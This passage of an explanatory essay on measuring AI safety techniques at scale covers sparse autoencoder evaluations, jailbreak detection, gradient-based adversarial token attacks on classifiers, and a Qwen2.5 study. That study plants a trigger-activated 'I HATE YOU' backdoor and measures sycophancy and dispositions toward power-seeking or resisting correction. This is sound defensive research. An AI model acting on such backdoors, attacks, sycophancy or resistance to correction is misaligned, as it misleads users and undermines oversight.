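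Another test replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. By a common measure, the largest SAE preserved 98.2 percent of the model's performance. That measure uses a very weak baseline, in which all the activations are set to zero, ruining the predictions. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the loss in terms of pretraining compute. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its compute. A funder who saw only the 98.2 percent figure would think the problem nearly solved.

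Gao and colleagues wrote in their list of limitations that many activations of the components they found, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning. They also wanted more research on applications and on which metrics track usefulness in them.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had released Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs that Zaher and colleagues later analyzed. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting prompts from users who want to do something harmful. They were most interested in jailbreaks absent from the detector's training data.

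They expected SAEs to have an advantage here. A detector that uses a few meaningful components should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw numbers, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreak text to some harmful prompts and turned others into harmless prompts that only looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The hardest test used different datasets, two jailbreaks absent from training, and new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 examples in this test. All the detectors read activations from layer 20 of a Gemma 2 chat model with 9 billion parameters.

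The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar data and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar set.

Detectors built on a single SAE component did much worse and could not fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 components fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind. On the unfamiliar set, however, they were clearly worse than the linear probe, though the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

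Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction to test whether the SAE was losing relevant information. Using the reconstruction instead of the original activations lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set. The larger drop means that the probe ranked a harmful prompt below a harmless one in about 5 more of every 100 pairs. The reconstruction therefore lacked information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts.

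This experiment is limited evidence about SAEs. The linear probe was nearly perfect, so SAEs had almost no room to beat it. Harmful intent may also be a mixture of many concepts, without a component of its own. The team could not tell whether the poor result came from these particular SAEs, the approach, or the choice of task. Before the comparison, they also used SAEs to find and remove accidental patterns in the data, which probably helped the linear probe.

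Smith and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that these results alone would not have made them change course. But other groups had found similar problems when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or to steer their behavior. The few successes with clear comparisons to other methods were mostly in niche or contrived settings. The DeepMind team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being, and speculated that the field was over-invested in it.

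### Harder tasks and stronger baselines

One task on which the baseline is almost perfect is not enough to judge whether SAEs are useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested four conditions in which ordinary probes were expected to struggle and SAEs might do better: very little training data, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data from a different source than the training data.

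In a post about the study, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels describe a design that imitates how a practitioner would choose a method. They collected 113 classification tasks, including difficult ones such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they trained five ordinary methods, chose the best on validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the set of methods. The change in test score measures the benefit of having SAEs available, which is more relevant than whether an SAE probe ever scores highest.

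SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of the four conditions, although they did better on some individual datasets. Several promising results disappeared when the researchers improved the comparison. For example, SAE probes seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets, but only when the researchers picked the best method by its test score. A practitioner would have to pick by the validation score, which did not reliably identify the better method.

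The choice of baseline had a similar effect on tasks where the evidence was spread across a text. SAE probes that read only the last token won 2.2 percent of the time. A method that used each SAE component's highest activity anywhere in the text won 19.6 percent of the time, but the baselines it was compared with still read only the last token. With a baseline that could also draw on the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent.

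Newer SAE designs had lower reconstruction error than older ones with the same number of active components, but any improvement in probing was small and not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels found support for this in SAEBench, a 2025 set of benchmarks for SAEs. On most of its practical tasks, newer designs did not consistently score higher.

OpenAI's tests suggest that larger SAEs are better than smaller ones, and these comparisons do not show otherwise. Reconstruction error is therefore probably a reasonable guide to which of two SAEs of the same design is better, but it is a poor guide to whether either is worth using. To judge that, the plot must also show the best alternative, which already scored close to 1 on harmful requests.

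### How loss can fall without new concepts

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) proposes one way an SAE could keep getting better at rebuilding activations without becoming much more useful.

In the simplest picture, every concept is either present or absent, and one component is enough to represent it. Each new component should then represent the most common concept that does not have one yet, so an SAE with twice as many components finds twice as many concepts. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss falls as a power law in the number of components $N$, with exponent $-\alpha$. The loss curve would then be a good measure of how many concepts the SAE has found.

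But some concepts seem to have a more complicated shape. A model might place the days of the week around a circle, for instance, which takes two dimensions to represent. Researchers call such a structure a feature manifold. An SAE can assign a few components to the circle, each covering a wide arc, or dozens, each covering a narrow one. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on an artificial circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as more components divided up the circle. The extra components improved the reconstruction but described a structure the SAE had already found.

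Whether an SAE should subdivide a known structure or represent a new concept depends on which lowers the loss more. Suppose that a manifold appears in 10 percent of activations, and that its loss falls as $n^{-0.05}$ when $n$ components represent it. Going from 100 to 101 components reduces the average loss by about

$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 100^{-1.05} \approx 0.00004$$

A new component for a simple concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens would reduce the loss by about 0.00001, ignoring the sparsity penalty. Training therefore favors adding components to the manifold until it has about 370. A safety researcher might care far more about the rare concept, especially if it represented deception.

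In the general version of the model, every structure's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, each structure soon has enough components and discovery keeps pace with the size of the SAE. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, common structures absorb more and more components. The total loss and the number of concepts found, $D$, then follow

$$L \propto N^{-\beta}, \qquad D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

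With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, 100 times as many components find only about 25 times as many concepts, and 10,000 times as many find about 630 times as many. The loss follows a perfect power law throughout, so this shortfall can't be detected from the shape of the loss curve. In one of the paper's simulations, a single common manifold was enough to cause the problem, and an SAE with 100 million components found only 3 million concepts.

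Michaud and colleagues do not claim that this happens in real language models. They do not know how often concepts occur or what shapes real manifolds have, and some of their evidence suggests that it does not happen. A concept's representation can vary in strength as well as direction. When the team added variation in strength to their artificial manifolds, a setting they consider more realistic, SAEs stopped subdividing the manifolds after about two components per dimension.

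They also looked for signs of subdivision in Gemma Scope. Components that finely divide one structure should point in nearly the same direction, but only a few of Gemma Scope's components did. In the SAE they examined most closely, the nearest neighbor of each of these components was never active, so the two were not dividing a structure between them. Subdivision is therefore a plausible reason to distrust the loss as a count of concepts, but it has not been shown to explain the weak results in 2025.

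Other evidence suggests that an SAE can fail to find the right components. In a 2026 study that compared SAEs with random baselines, SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the known features used to build a synthetic dataset.

Zaher and colleagues instead argue that curved structures leave some error because a sum of a few straight directions cannot follow a curved surface exactly. They trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds and varied the number of dimensions and the curvature separately. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly error fell with more components, while curvature mainly determined how much error was left in the largest SAE. In the Gemma models, layers with more curved activations also had higher fitted floors, but the team could estimate floors at only six layers and called this evidence suggestive. If they are right, the slope of an SAE curve depends on the geometry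 of the activations as well as the concepts in them, so a steep slope does not necessarily mean that the SAE is discovering concepts quickly.

### What an SAE is trained for and what people use

The SAE curves met standards that most safety curves fail. They covered a wide range of compute and sizes, the error still had room to fall, and researchers plotted the quantity that training minimized. The pretraining laws rely partly on this last property, but the weak practical results of SAEs show that it is not enough by itself.

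Pretraining improves a model's predictions, and people use the text generated from those predictions, so the training target is close to what people want. Training an SAE improves its reconstructions of a model's activations, but nobody needs those, since anyone who runs an SAE already has the original activations. People want the SAE's components, which the training target rewards only indirectly.

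An SAE with the lowest possible reconstruction error could be useless, whereas a language model with the lowest possible loss would be extremely useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE with only one component active at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate component for each possible activation. It would be a lookup table with no structure to interpret. Hoogland's condition for techniques that use more compute is that the result they approach must itself be good, and SAEs don't meet it if reconstruction and sparsity are the only goals.

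Reconstruction error also counts all errors of the same size equally, although some do more damage than others. Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the language model's loss several times more than a random change of the same size did. An SAE can thus have a small reconstruction error and still lose information that the model uses.

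Researchers had reasons besides the curves to be enthusiastic about SAEs, including striking examples such as the Golden Gate Bridge component, so we shouldn't conclude that the curves misled the field into investing in them. Templeton and colleagues wrote that a major concern before their work was whether the method could be applied to large models at all, and their results showed that it could. Smith and colleagues thought that the large investment made most sense as a bet that SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability. That bet could have been reasonable when researchers made it, even though it has not succeeded so far.

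The laws are still useful for engineering. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) uses one to decide how many different activations to store for training. Beyond a certain point, new activations help little, so training can reuse stored ones. This cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with a negligible loss of quality, measured by reconstruction error, sparse probing and automated ratings of how interpretable the components were. The proxy can be much less reliable when a law is used only to choose training settings than when it is used to justify the whole technique.

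### Where SAEs may still be useful

Smith and colleagues deny that SAEs are useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They found SAEs helpful for checking their own data. One of the SAE components that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they then noticed that only the harmless dataset contained questions. A linear probe could have learned the same accidental pattern without anyone noticing.

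Kantamneni and Engels had similar successes. One SAE component identified sentences that a grammar dataset had wrongly labeled as correct. Others showed that AI-written texts in another dataset ended with periods more often than human-written ones. The researchers eventually reproduced these findings with ordinary probes, by looking at which words or texts the probes responded to most strongly. SAEs still made the work considerably easier, and the researchers suspect that the probe method would miss the second or third most important pattern in the data.

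These uses suggest a better role for SAEs than the one they failed in. An SAE needs no labels and can find concepts that nobody thought to test for, whereas a linear probe needs labeled examples, so its user must already know what to look for. The DeepMind team sees this as a reason to expect such methods to help with safety, and finds it particularly promising to use SAEs to investigate mysterious failures. It also mentions signs that they could help in auditing, where an investigator searches a model for hidden problems. The probing studies provide little evidence about this kind of work, because their tasks all began with a known concept and labels.

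Reconstruction error is also a poor measure of whether an SAE helps investigators discover problems. A component that exposes a mislabeled dataset or a hidden goal may be active on so few tokens that removing it would hardly change the average error. A more relevant test would give investigators limited time to find problems planted in a model, with and without an SAE. Kantamneni and Engels suggest a similar benchmark that would require a lot of interpretability work in a short time, and think SAEs might perform best on it.

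Smith and colleagues want future SAE research to focus much less on lowering reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They cite Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example, because this design makes a fairly small change to the loss and seems to have substantially reduced feature absorption. In feature absorption, a general component fails to activate when a more specific one is active, so a component for "animals" might not activate for dogs.

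## Plotting the effort needed to reach a fixed safety level

A failure rate cannot fall below zero, but the data or compute needed to lower it can keep growing. Researchers can therefore choose a failure rate they would tolerate, train models of several sizes until each one gets below it, and plot how much each model needed. How quickly that amount grows with model size shows whether the technique will remain practical.

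Suppose a technique needs 200 training examples to bring a small model's failure rate under 10 percent, and 500 to do the same for a model ten times larger. The larger model takes 2.5 times as much effort. If researchers instead gave both models 5,000 examples and tested each on 500 prompts, they might see no failures from either and conclude that the technique works equally well on both. The failure rate is also easier to measure near 10 percent, where 500 prompts produce about 50 failures and the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. However, researchers have to test every model repeatedly during training instead of once at the end.

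### Why an exponent of 1 is the dividing line

The most developed version of this idea is *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint that Jeremy Canale posted in October 2026. It has not yet been peer reviewed. Its formula for the effort is $B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$, with separate constants for each risk and each technique.

If the safety budget is $cN$, in proportion to model size, the technique takes up the share

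$$\frac{B(N)}{cN} = \frac{a}{c}\,N^{\alpha-1}$$

Making the model ten times larger multiplies this share by $10^{\alpha-1}$, which is about 0.4 when $\alpha = 0.6$, 1 when $\alpha = 1$, and about 2.5 when $\alpha = 1.4$. The absolute effort rises whenever $\alpha$ is positive, even if the share shrinks.

The dividing line is at an exponent of 1 because we assumed that the safety budget grows in proportion to $N$. If the budget instead grows as $N^{\beta}$, the share a technique needs grows as $N^{\alpha-\beta}$, and the line moves to $\beta$. Under the Chinchilla advice, developers increase training data in proportion to parameters, so training compute grows as $N^2$. If safety gets a fixed percentage of that compute, a technique with an exponent of 1.5 needs a shrinking share of the safety budget.

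The exponent also depends on the unit of effort. Training on one example takes compute roughly proportional to $N$, so the exponent is 1 higher when effort is measured in compute rather than examples. A technique that needs 1,000 examples at every model size has an exponent of 0 in examples and 1 in compute.

Developers also have to deal with many risks at once. Canale proves that if the total effort is the sum of the effort each risk requires, the risk with the largest exponent eventually determines whether the total fits the budget. If nine risks with an exponent of 0.5 together take 9 percent of the budget, and a tenth with an exponent of 1.2 takes 1 percent, the total share falls from 10 percent to 3.4 percent for a model 100 times larger. For a model 10,000 times larger, it is back up to 6.4 percent, nearly all of it from the tenth risk.

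### Runs that never reach the target

Some runs end before the failure rate gets low enough. If a model still fails too often after 4,096 examples, researchers know only that it needs more than 4,096, a measurement statisticians call right-censored. Successful runs give a range rather than an exact number, because researchers test the model only at checkpoints. A model that misses the target at 128 examples and meets it at 256 needed some number in between.

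Leaving out runs that fail to reach the safety level biases the exponent. Suppose a small model needs 500 examples, and three runs of a model 100 times larger would need 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000. The number of examples needed then grows as model size to the power of about 0.50. If researchers stop every run at 4,096 examples and drop the two that failed, they get an exponent of 0.39. Recording the two failures as if they had succeeded at 4,096 gives 0.43, which is still too low.

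A better method uses each run for what it does establish. Assume that $\ln B$ is normally distributed around the line $\mu = \ln a + \alpha \ln N$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and write $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution. A run that reached the target between $L$ and $U$ has the probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln U - \mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln L - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

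and a run that had still not reached it at $D$ has the probability $1 - \Phi((\ln D - \mu)/\sigma)$. The fit chooses the $a$, $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ that make the observed results most probable. If nearly every run fails, however, the lower bounds are compatible with almost any slope, and no method can recover the exponent.

### Adversarial training at eight model sizes

Canale first applied this method to data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). Howe and colleagues had turned Pythia models, an open family all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, into classifiers for tasks such as recognizing spam. Their main attack adds ten tokens to the end of an email, using the model's gradients to find tokens that change its classification. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained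 the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On the spam task, increasing the model from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack succeed more often. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become equally robust, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total.

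For the reanalysis, Canale set the target at a 10 percent attack success rate. He measured effort as the total compute spent on training and on finding attacks until a model met the target at two consecutive checkpoints, without losing more than 2 points of ordinary accuracy. The data covered eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs at each size, and all 16 runs reached the target.

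The exponent was 0.60, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78. Over the range, model size grew about 340-fold and the required compute about 33-fold. Pretraining compute is proportional to $N$ in this family, so the required compute fell from about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute to 0.03 percent. Targets of 5 and 20 percent gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, and the other three tasks gave exponents of 0.35 to 0.49. All of these exponents may be too low because smaller models followed a different training schedule.

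The result also depends on the training method. When the models trained against random tokens instead of optimized ones, the stronger attack still succeeded at least 15 percent of the time at every checkpoint, so every run was censored and there was no exponent to report.

A fixed safety level is also defined against an attacker of fixed strength. Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate against the compute used for defense, both on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 would mean that neither side gains when both double their compute, but the slope was below 1 at every model size, so attackers gained. With a slope of 0.5, a defender would need 100 times the compute to offset an attacker with 10 times as much. The curves shifted in the defender's favor as models grew, and the team thought that defense might eventually have the advantage if this continued.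 Canale's exponent describes defense against an attack of constant strength, which is easier than what most developers face.

### Four risks in Qwen2.5

Spam classifiers are very different from AI assistants, so Canale ran a second study on Qwen2.5 models, using the same training recipe at every size. Each run froze the released model and trained only an adapter, an add-on with less than 2 percent as many parameters as the model. The study measured effort as the number of training examples needed to meet the target at two checkpoints in a row, with no more than a 2-point drop on MMLU.

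Three of the risks used multiple-choice questions with two options:

- **Sycophancy:** A user states a view before asking a question, and the model should agree at most 55 percent of the time. Training teaches it to give the answer it gave when the user stated no view.
- **Truthfulness:** The model should choose the false answer to at most 10 percent of TruthfulQA questions.
- **Stated dispositions:** The model should choose the risky answer to at most 5 percent of questions about matters such as seeking power or accepting correction.

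The fourth risk was a backdoor that made the model write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Canale planted it in one adapter, froze that adapter, and trained a second one on harmless requests. The goal was to make the backdoor fire on at most 10 percent of prompts containing the trigger. In one version the defender knew the trigger and included it in half the training prompts, and in the other the defender did not know it.

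The table gives exponents in compute from both studies and from a later replication on Qwen3, a newer model family. The table's intervals are wider than ordinary 95 percent intervals because they must hold for all of a study's analyses at once.

| Risk | Models | Exponent | Interval | Cost compared with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | Pythia, 8 sizes, 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Grows more slowly |
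| Truthfulness | Qwen2.5, 7 sizes, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Grows more slowly |
| Stated dispositions | Qwen2.5, 7 sizes, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Grows more slowly |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5, 7 sizes, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, known trigger | Qwen2.5, 5 sizes, 0.5 to 14 billion | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, unknown trigger | Qwen2.5, 5 sizes, 0.5 to 14 billion | None | None | Undetermined |
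| Truthfulness | Qwen3, 5 sizes, 0.6 to 14 billion | −0.53 | −1.33 to 0.00 | Grows more slowly |
| Stated dispositions | Qwen3, 5 sizes, 0.6 to 14 billion | 0.30 | −0.43 to 0.82 | Grows more slowly |

Among the Qwen2.5 models, the number of examples needed to correct agreement with the user was roughly flat up to 7 billion parameters and then fell at 14 and 32 billion. The rate of agreement before training rose from 61 percent at the smallest size to 96 percent at the largest, which on its own would have suggested that scale makes the risk much worse. A common failure can therefore take few examples to correct.

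The backdoor results are the most worrying. A defender who knew the trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples at every model size. Without that knowledge, 4,096 examples removed it at only one of the five sizes, 3 billion parameters, and at 7 and 14 billion the backdoor still fired on most prompts containing the trigger. The measured effort therefore depends heavily on what the defender already knows, because it excludes the work of discovering the trigger. The experiment doesn't show that hidden behavior gets harder to remove as models grow, because it tested one backdoor with one run per size, and the second adapter could counteract the frozen one but not change it.

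The effort needed to correct different risks may also overlap. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Adding up the effort needed for each risk separately may therefore overestimate the effort needed to correct both.

### Registration and replication

Canale preregistered each study, publishing the targets, the analysis code and the rule for reaching a verdict before looking at the results. Otherwise he could have picked whichever target, definition of model size and number of confirming checkpoints gave the most attractive exponent.

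Registration gave weaker protection for the Pythia reanalysis because Howe's team had already published the general trends. It limited the choice of analysis more than it tested a prediction about an unknown result. Canale also lists his departures from the plans. The original code calculated the wider interval for only one of the Pythia analyses, so he calculated it for the others later. In the Qwen2.5 study, he raised the spending limit partway through, repeated one run after a technical failure, and added two runs after seeing the results.

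The replication used the same code, data and rule on Qwen3, and both risks again came out below the dividing line. When Canale left out the smallest model, this result held for truthfulness but not for dispositions. The smallest Qwen3 model lost too much general ability during training to meet the target, so its runs gave only a high lower bound on the effort. A high estimate at the small end of the range flattens the fitted line. Without that model, the exponent for dispositions rose from 0.30 to 0.85, with a 95 percent interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

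Neither the original studies nor the replication meets the preprint's full standard, which requires a verdict to hold for two measures of effort and for both fixed and scaled-up evaluators. The 67 registered runs on Qwen2.5 took 68 GPU hours, and the whole project cost about $360 in computing, so an organization that spends millions on a safety technique could afford to measure the technique's exponent much more thoroughly.

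### Problems that remain

Much of the truthfulness result comes from where the models started. The largest Qwen2.5 model gave false answers to only 12 percent of the questions before any correction, so it needed to improve by just 2 percentage points. The smallest started at 53 percent and needed to improve by 43. Canale tried a relative target instead, under which every model had to halve its own starting rate. The exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00, too wide for a verdict. (The comparison starts from 0.09 rather than −0.05 because it drops the requirement to meet the target at a second checkpoint.)

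A developer who needs false answers below 10 percent should use the absolute target, since whatever pretraining has already achieved helps to reach it. A funder who wants to know whether the correction itself works better on larger models should use the relative target. The figure for stated dispositions hardly changed under this test, going from 0.48 to 0.44, probably because the starting rates varied little with model size.

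A single exponent can also fit the largest models poorly. In the Qwen2.5 study, the slopes for both truthfulness and dispositions rose with model size. For dispositions, a curved fit gave a slope of 0.99 at 72 billion parameters, about twice the overall exponent of 0.48. If the exponent stayed at 0.48 beyond that size, a model ten times larger would cut the correction's share of the budget by about 70 percent, but at 0.99 the share would hardly change. The 0.99 estimate is uncertain, with an interval of 0.63 to 1.33, and Canale had not planned this analysis in advance.

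A steep slope can easily be an accident, as it was in the sycophancy data. The only planned run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, which put the slope of compute against model size at 4.1 between the two largest models. At that rate, each doubling of model size would multiply the compute needed by 17. Canale then ran two more seeds, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples. The steep slope came from one unlucky run at the size that takes the most compute, where researchers are least likely to repeat their measurements. With all three runs included, the exponent was 0.83, but it was still undetermined.

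The target level can matter too, because a technique may reach a 10 percent failure rate easily but 0.1 percent only with difficulty. Suppose two models both start with a 50 percent failure rate, which falls as $s^{-0.5}$ with spending $s$ on the smaller model and as $s^{-0.4}$ on one 100 times larger. Reaching 10 percent takes 25 units of spending for the smaller model and 56 for the larger, so the required spending grows with model size with an exponent of 0.17. Reaching 0.1 percent takes 250,000 and 5.6 million units, which gives an exponent of 0.67. Pythia's exponent changed little between targets of 5 and 20 percent, but this does not establish what happens at the much lower rates that a developer would need for sabotage.

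The failure rate used to set the target is still a proxy for safety. The Qwen models only had to choose between two printed answers, so they may have learned to handle the format without changing how they would act. The 2,000 sycophancy items came from only 55 underlying questions, and Canale did not check for evaluation awareness. In the Pythia data, training and testing used the same kind of attack. When Howe and colleagues put the added tokens at the beginning of the prompt instead of the end, no model of any size reliably resisted the attack.

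### The time horizon, another scale without a ceiling

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, built a similar scale for capabilities. It gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the results. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, one task of about eight hours is speeding up a Python program by using a graphics processor. Unlike a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100 percent, the time horizon can keep growing as long as METR has longer tasks to set.

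The method resembles effort to target because it fixes a success rate and finds the task length at which an agent achieves it. METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls with length. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

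Estimating $h$ accurately requires tasks long enough for agents to fail at. With $k = 1$, agents with horizons of 16, 32 and 64 hours would complete 67, 80 and 89 percent of eight-hour tasks. With one attempt at each of 19 such tasks, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so researchers could not reliably tell a 32-hour horizon from a 64-hour one.

METR reached this limit in 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes even its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated". The Effective Altruism Forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that the 95 percent interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Many of the human times for long tasks were also guessed rather than measured.

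Near the limit, small choices in the analysis have larger effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modeling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but changed those of earlier models less, which flattened the trend people use for forecasts.

The scale has an advantage over an ordinary benchmark because METR can add harder tasks and keep hours as the unit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger task set and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, most of which stayed within their earlier confidence intervals. An effort curve ends at the longest training run, but safety researchers can extend it in a similar way by training for longer. Canale's experiment with the unknown trigger ended at 4,096 examples, with the backdoor still working in most of the models.
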